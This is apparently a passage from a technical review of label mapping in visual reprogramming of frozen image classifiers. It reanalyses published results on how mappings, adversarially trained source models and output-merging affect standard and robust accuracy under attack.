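|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | 38 | 4 | 22 | 6 | 30 |
| Spear thistle | 1 | 31 | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| Oxeye daisy, before training | 3 | 5 | 27 | 33 | 32 |
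| Oxeye daisy, after some training | 2 | 4 | 45 | 21 | 28 |

Random mapping might assign marigolds, thistles and oxeye daisies to "tench", "goldfish" and "white shark". Frequency-based mapping assigns marigolds to "orange", thistles to "cardoon" and oxeye daisies to "hen", and keeps those choices. Iterative mapping starts the same way but later moves oxeye daisies from "hen" to "daisy". The frequency-based and iterative pairs come from Chen and colleagues' experiments.

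Their results for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet show how much the choice can matter. The figures are standard accuracy in per cent.

| New task | Random | Frequency-based | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (102 kinds of flower) | 11.0 | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 12.9 | 18.1 | 24.8 |
| OxfordPets (37 breeds) | 9.3 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | 46.1 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
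| SVHN (digits from house numbers) | 73.5 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

The largest gain is on OxfordPets, because ImageNet includes many of the same breeds. The three mappings are within about two points of each other on SVHN, whose house numbers don't look much like any ImageNet class. On Flowers102, iterative mapping takes 20 minutes to train, compared with 14 for frequency-based mapping.

Zheng and colleagues expected frequency-based mapping to help with at most three of the ten new classes in the reprogramming tasks that failed, because the source model put nearly all the images into a few classes before prompt training.

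### Only the mapped outputs compete

Write $\tilde x$ for an image with its prompt and $f_s(\tilde x)$ for the source model's score for class $s$. The reprogrammed classifier picks the new class whose source class has the highest score:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_j f_{m(j)}(\tilde x).$$

In their experiments with ten new classes, Zheng and colleagues cut the ImageNet output layer down to the ten mapped classes, so the other 990 scores cannot affect the prediction.

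An attacker therefore has to close the gap between the correct class and its strongest mapped rival:

$$G(x)=f_{m(y)}(\tilde x)-\max_{j\neq y} f_{m(j)}(\tilde x).$$

To first order, an attacker with limit ε can change the difference between two scores $f_a$ and $f_b$ by

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x(f_a-f_b)\|_1,$$

where the sum runs over the pixel values that the attacker may change. An answer is safe if its lead over every mapped rival is larger than this reach. The mapping influences both quantities, since it determines which scores an attacker has to compare.

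In an invented example, a frozen classifier gives a photograph of an oxeye daisy these scores: daisy 4.0, hen 3.2, cardoon 1.5, orange 1.0, tench 0.4, white shark 0.3 and goldfish 0.1. The attacker can change the difference between any two scores by up to 2.0.

| Mapping | Score for "oxeye daisy" | Strongest rival | Gap | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Tench, 0.4 | White shark, 0.3 | 0.1 | No |
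| Frequency-based | Hen, 3.2 | Cardoon, 1.5 | 1.7 | No |
| Iterative | Daisy, 4.0 | Cardoon, 1.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| No mapping, all outputs compete | Daisy, 4.0 | Hen, 3.2 | 0.8 | No |

The last row describes the source model on its own task. An attacker can easily make that model label the daisy a hen, but the iterative mapping does not assign "hen" to any flower, so the same attack does not make the reprogrammed classifier predict the wrong flower. A reprogrammed classifier can therefore be harder to fool than its source model on the same image.

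The example holds the scores fixed, but prompt training would widen the gaps under any of the mappings. With a random mapping, nearly all of the gap has to come from the prompt. A good mapping gives many images a large gap before training, but it doesn't limit how far an attacker can shift the scores, which depends mainly on the frozen source model.

### Ordinary and robust source models

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *Exploring Visual Prompting* whether a reprogrammed classifier inherits robustness from its source model. They trained prompts for Flowers102, SVHN and DTD (a set of 47 textures) on one ordinary ImageNet model and three adversarially trained ones from RobustBench. They used no attacks during prompt training, then attacked the images with FGSM, a one-step method.

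Prompts on the ordinary model had no robustness. With prompts on the adversarially trained models, the classifiers kept some of their correct answers under attack, even though the source models were trained to resist attacks only on ImageNet photographs. This fits the earlier result that a fixed prompt can move an image but cannot change the function the frozen classifier computes. If small pixel changes have little effect on the scores over a wide region of inputs, moving images within that region preserves their robustness.

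However, Li and colleagues found no clear relation between the differences among the robust source models and the differences among the classifiers they reprogrammed from them. The source model at the top of a robustness leaderboard may therefore not give the most robust result on a new task.

The robust (adversarially trained) source models also had much lower standard accuracy. The table compares ordinary and robust versions of three architectures, using iterative mapping. Figures are in per cent.

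| New task | ResNet18, ordinary | ResNet18, hardened | ResNet50, ordinary | ResNet50, hardened | ViT-S, ordinary | ViT-S, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 29.03 | 18.88 | 26.23 | 17.70 | 77.51 | 14.29 |
| GTSRB | 52.86 | 17.47 | 53.94 | 17.64 | 60.96 | 21.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.08 | 11.60 | 38.87 | 11.51 | 34.19 | 11.25 |

ViT-S is a small vision transformer, and its ordinary and hardened versions may differ in more than adversarial training.

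The loss may occur because a prompt also works by changing pixels, so a network that responds weakly to an attacker's changes may also respond weakly to the prompt. This cannot fully explain the loss, because a prompt may be far larger than ε, and in 2018 adversarial training made no difference to reprogramming for MNIST digits. A weaker response may matter more on the harder tasks in this table.

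Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on what the prompts look like. On ordinary models the learned patterns resemble random noise, while on robust models they contain textures and recognisable shapes, including what looks like a bird. The gradients of robust models are known to follow features that people can see, and prompt training follows those gradients. This explains the prompts' appearance better than it explains the robustness, because recognisable shapes in a prompt do not by themselves limit how far an attacker can move the scores.

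The main weakness of these tests is that they use FGSM, a weaker attack than PGD. Li and colleagues also do not give ε or say whether the gradient passed through the prompt. Their figures are therefore best read as upper limits on robustness, useful for comparing mappings with each other but not for comparison with the CIFAR-10 or CLIP results.

### Converting the results to robust accuracy

Li and colleagues attack only the images that the classifier gets right without an attack. What they call adversarial accuracy is the share of *those* images that it still gets right afterwards, whereas robust accuracy counts all test images. Multiplying by standard accuracy converts one into the other:

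$$\frac{\text{right after attack}}{\text{all images}}=\frac{\text{right before attack}}{\text{all images}}\times\frac{\text{right after attack}}{\text{right before attack}}.$$

The formula for standard accuracy in *Exploring Visual Prompting* almost certainly contains a misprint. Its numerator is the number of images classified correctly *after* the attack, which would make it a formula for robust accuracy. But the standard accuracies given for an ordinary ResNet18 with iterative mapping are 29.03%, 52.86% and 25.08%, close to the 27.9%, 52.0% and 24.8% that Chen and colleagues measured on the same datasets without any attack.

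The table gives the converted results for the adversarially trained ResNet18, in per cent. "Kept" is the study's own measure.

| New task | Random: standard | Random: kept | Random: robust | Iterative: standard | Iterative: kept | Iterative: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.53 | 75.07 | 2.7 | 11.60 | 65.34 | 7.6 |
| EuroSAT | 50.72 | 46.45 | 23.6 | 59.20 | 41.21 | 24.4 |
| Flowers102 | 5.24 | 33.33 | 1.7 | 18.88 | 40.65 | 7.7 |
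| DTD | 4.02 | 26.47 | 1.1 | 15.96 | 41.11 | 6.6 |
| GTSRB | 12.42 | 53.03 | 6.6 | 17.47 | 68.96 | 12.0 |
| OxfordPets | 3.27 | 5.83 | 0.2 | 16.60 | 32.84 | 5.5 |
| StanfordCars (196 models) | 0.57 | 13.04 | 0.1 | 1.90 | 20.26 | 0.4 |
| SVHN | 32.23 | 71.67 | 23.1 | 34.47 | 61.67 | 21.3 |

Li and colleagues cite the first two rows as evidence that a better mapping does not guarantee better inheritance of robustness. On CIFAR-100, the share of correct answers kept under attack was almost ten points lower with iterative mapping than with random mapping, but iterative mapping got far more answers right. Of the 10,000 test images, random mapping classified 353 correctly, and 265 of those survived the attack. Iterative mapping classified 1,160 correctly, and 758 survived. Choosing a mapping by the study's measure would therefore favor random mapping, which gives nearly 500 fewer correct answers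 under attack.

The measure falls because the set of images it counts changes. A poor mapping classifies few images correctly, and these may well be the ones with unusually large margins. A better mapping also gets images right by smaller margins, and an attacker can overturn more of these. Including them lowers the average, even though each one that survives the attack is a gain.

The reversal on EuroSAT is much weaker. With iterative mapping, the model classified 687 more of the 8,100 images correctly, but only 68 more correctly under attack. The difference of 68 could be chance, so the safest reading is that iterative mapping left robust accuracy about the same.

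Li and colleagues ran the same comparison on four robust source models and eight datasets. By their measure, iterative mapping did worse than random mapping in 14 of the 32 cases. By robust accuracy it did worse in only three, all on SVHN. (In a fourth case, ViT-S on Flowers102, both mappings left exactly 76 images correct.)

About 20% of the digits in the SVHN test set are ones, so a classifier that always predicted "1" would have a robust accuracy of about 20%. Across four models and two mappings, robust accuracy on SVHN ranges from 17.9% to 23.1%. Neither mapping gives much real robustness there, so random mapping's lead on three of the models is weak evidence that it is better.

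### The size of the picture

The study's measure varies between datasets in a way that has little to do with the mapping. The images in CIFAR-100, GTSRB and SVHN are 32 × 32 pixels, and those in the other five datasets are 128 × 128. In seven of the eight combinations of source model and mapping, the classifier kept a larger share of its correct answers on all three small-image datasets than on any of the other five. (The exception is Wide-ResNet50-2, a wider version of ResNet50, with iterative mapping.)

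This may be because the attacker has less reach on smaller pictures. If the prompt is a frame that fills the rest of a 224 × 224 canvas, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments with the same image sizes, and the attack cannot touch the frame, the attacker can change 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 picture and 49,152 in a 128 × 128 picture, sixteen times as many. The formula for the attacker's reach therefore has fewer terms to sum for the smaller picture.

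The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible reading of the pattern. A simple test would be to reprogram the same model for one dataset at several picture sizes. Shrinking the picture also removes detail, and for a defender the loss in standard accuracy could easily outweigh the benefit of a smaller target.

### Merging outputs before the mapping

To recover some of the lost standard accuracy, Li and colleagues propose Prompt Boundary Loosening (PBL). It divides the source model's outputs into groups and keeps only the highest score in each group:

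$$I_g=\max_{k\in V_g} f_k(\tilde x),$$

where $V_g$ is the set of source classes in group $g$. The label mapping then assigns each new class to one group instead of one source class. Prompt training proceeds as usual, with the source model still frozen.

In the table of flower predictions, the source model labels 31 of 100 thistles "cardoon" and 16 "hen", so a group containing both classes would capture 47 of them. But the group would also capture other flowers, including 38 of 100 oxeye daisies before training, compared with 5 for "cardoon" alone.

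Merging scores by taking the maximum of each group does not amplify an attack's changes, even though the attacker has several scores to work on in each group. Suppose an attack changes each score by at most $c$. No score in the group can rise above the old maximum plus $c$, and the score that was highest can fall by at most $c$. The group's maximum therefore changes by at most $c$, and the gap between two groups changes by at most $2c$, the same limit as for two single scores.

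An attack that doesn't change the prediction when each group is scored by its maximum can change it when the scores are summed. For example, one group might have scores of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and a rival group 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4. An attack lowers each score in the first group by 0.2 and raises each in the second by 0.2. The maxima go from 2.0 against 1.5 to 1.8 against 1.7, so the first group still wins. The sums go from 3.5 against 2.8 to 2.9 against 3.4, so the second group wins.

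This argument bounds how much an attacker can change the scores, but it doesn't bound the gap, which may shrink if a rival group contains a high score that no class used before. The constant $c$ must also be large enough to cover the most sensitive score in either group. Whether PBL helps overall therefore has to be tested by experiment.

The description of PBL is inconsistent about its one setting, the loosening factor $T$. In the formulas, $T$ is the number of groups, so $T=1$ would merge all 1,000 outputs into one group, leaving no way to distinguish classes. But in the experiments, $T=1$ means no merging. The first version of the study, *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), lists $T=3$ for Flowers102 and $T=4$ for CIFAR-100. Three groups could not represent 102 flowers one-to-one. These values make sense only if $T$ is the number of outputs in each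 group, which gives about 333 groups for Flowers102 and 250 for CIFAR-100.

It is also unclear which outputs PBL merges. In the formulas, they are neighbours on the ImageNet list, but according to the text of the 2025 version, they are combined at random. The difference could matter for OxfordPets, where $T$ was 15. ImageNet lists its 118 dog breeds one after another, so merging neighbours would put them in only eight or nine groups, while OxfordPets has 25 dog breeds to tell apart. Since PBL raised accuracy on OxfordPets in most cases, random groups seem more likely.

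### What merging gains

PBL raised standard accuracy in 62 of 64 comparisons across four robust source models, eight datasets and two mappings. The average gain was 1.9 points. The largest was on OxfordPets with ResNet50 and iterative mapping, where standard accuracy rose from 27.15% to 33.74%. The two losses, both with ViT-S, were about one point or less.

The study measures robustness as the share of correct answers kept under attack, and this share fell in 17 of the 64 cases. When the shares are converted to robust accuracy, only four cases show a fall. Three used ViT-S with random mapping (on Flowers102, SVHN and StanfordCars), and the fourth used Wide-ResNet50-2 with iterative mapping on DTD. Li and colleagues give part of the reason, which is that PBL produces more correct answers that an attack could change, but they do not apply the same reasoning when they compare the two mappings.

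Robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points on average. The largest rise was on EuroSAT with Wide-ResNet50-2 and random mapping, from 23.0% to 29.7%. Many of the other gains are small, including some that look large in the study. One of its main examples is DTD with ResNet18 and random mapping, where the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack rose from 26.47% to 39.36%. The model still classified only 37 of 1,692 attacked images correctly, one more than it would have by naming the same texture every time.

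The gains with iterative mapping are more convincing because the starting classifier is better. On ResNet18, for instance, PBL raised robust accuracy on Flowers102 from 7.7% to 10.2%. But 10.2% is still low, and a stronger attack than FGSM would probably lower it further.

Li and colleagues argue that PBL works by relaxing the complicated class boundaries of robust models, and they show that training with it starts from a lower loss. However, PBL also raised standard accuracy on ordinary source models in 16 of 18 comparisons. A simpler explanation that fits both kinds of model is that images of one new class tend to spread over several source classes, and a one-to-one mapping uses only one of them. Multi-label mapping, an earlier method that Zheng and colleagues describe, also uses this spread by assigning several source classes to each new class.

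### Adversarial training on a robust source model

A defender can also train the prompt against attacks, as in U-AVP, but with a source model that is already robust. Li and colleagues tried this with ResNet50, with and without PBL. They evidently used iterative mapping, since the standard accuracies match their results for that method. The table gives the figures in per cent, with robust accuracy converted as before.

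| Prompt training | Flowers102: standard | Flowers102: robust | DTD: standard | DTD: robust | OxfordPets: standard | OxfordPets: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.70 | 6.1 | 18.38 | 7.9 | 27.15 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial | 16.16 | 8.6 | 17.61 | 9.1 | 24.83 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary, with PBL | 22.45 | 7.8 | 20.45 | 10.4 | 33.74 | 12.9 |
| Adversarial, with PBL | 19.20 | 10.1 | 19.27 | 9.9 | 31.53 | 12.0 |

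Without PBL, adversarial training helped on Flowers102, helped slightly on DTD and hurt on OxfordPets. The gain on DTD was only 20 test images (154 correct under attack instead of 134), small enough to be chance. With PBL, adversarial training helped only on Flowers102.

The study's measure, the share of correct answers kept under attack, is again misleading. On Flowers102, adversarial training without PBL raised this share by almost 19 points, from 34.36% to 53.27%. Robust accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, because the classifier labels fewer than one in five images correctly even before an attack.

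Adversarial training took about six times as long per epoch as ordinary training and used about 1.5 times the computing resources, while PBL added no noticeable time. Ordinary training with PBL had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training without it on DTD and OxfordPets, and came within a point of it on Flowers102. Merging the outputs is therefore the better first step, unless a defender cares most about attacks on a task like Flowers102 and has the time and computing resources to combine the two methods.

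Li and colleagues do not specify the attack they used in training. It probably took several steps, since a one-step attack would only about double the training time. If so, the comparison may understate the benefit of adversarially trained prompts over ordinary ones, because it tested them only with FGSM, a one-step attack. A multi-step test could show a larger benefit.

Without PBL, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points, far less than the drop for U-AVP on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. This is probably because attacks raise the loss less on a robust source model, so a prompt that overwhelms the image has less benefit in training. But standard accuracy was also much lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

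### Mappings that use every output

Newer mappings give up the one-to-one rule altogether. Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, compute each new class's score as a weighted sum of all the source model's outputs plus an offset. If $z$ is the list of 1,000 outputs, the scores are

$$\omega^\top z+b .$$

The weights come from a single pass through the training images, with no prompt training. Let $\mu_c$ be the average output for new class $c$, and let $\Sigma$ be an estimated matrix describing how much outputs vary among images of the same class. The weights for class $c$ are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, which emphasises outputs that vary little within a class.

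With an ordinary ResNet-18 and the same image size for every method, the new mapping reached an average standard accuracy of 69.1% on 12 datasets. Iterative mapping reached 43.2%, even with a prompt trained for 200 epochs. On SVHN, the new mapping did worse than iterative mapping (60.6% compared with 78.3%), but 20 epochs of prompt training raised the new mapping's accuracy to 84.7%. Much of the low accuracy in earlier reprogramming experiments therefore came from the mapping rather than the prompt or the source model.

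Higher standard accuracy gives more images a chance to survive an attack, but the weights also change the attacker's reach. If an attack moves each output by at most $c$, it can move the gap between new classes $i$ and $j$ by

$$c\,\|\omega_i-\omega_j\|_1 .$$

For a one-to-one mapping this is the familiar $2c$. For weighted sums, it can be much larger relative to the gap, as an example with two independent outputs shows. The averages of two classes differ by 1 in output A, which varies within a class with a standard deviation of 1. They differ by only 0.1 in output B, but its standard deviation is 0.02. (Both outputs follow bell curves.)

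| Outputs used | Standard accuracy | Change per output that flips an average image |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 69% | 0.50 |
| A and B, weighted by $\Sigma^{-1}$ | 99% | 0.05 |

The second classifier is far more accurate because it relies almost entirely on output B, which is steady. This reliance also makes it fragile, since an attacker can change its prediction by moving B only slightly.

Li, Ansari and colleagues reduce such extreme weights by blending $\Sigma$ with a matrix that treats all outputs alike. In the example, a 10% blend would raise the change needed from 0.05 to 0.21, but standard accuracy would fall to 72%. They choose the amount of blending by accuracy on unattacked validation images, so here they would tend to choose the fragile, unblended version.

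A robust source model might keep even its steadiest outputs from moving as far as they do in the example, so the example does not show that the method is fragile in practice. The new linear layer on hardened CLIP encoders was trained against attacks, and its results suggest that combining all of a model's outputs can help when the training accounts for an attacker. The main experiments in *You Only Reprogram Once* use ordinary source models and measure accuracy without attacks. An obvious next experiment is to fit the same mapping to an adversarially trained ImageNet model and attack the result with AutoAttack.
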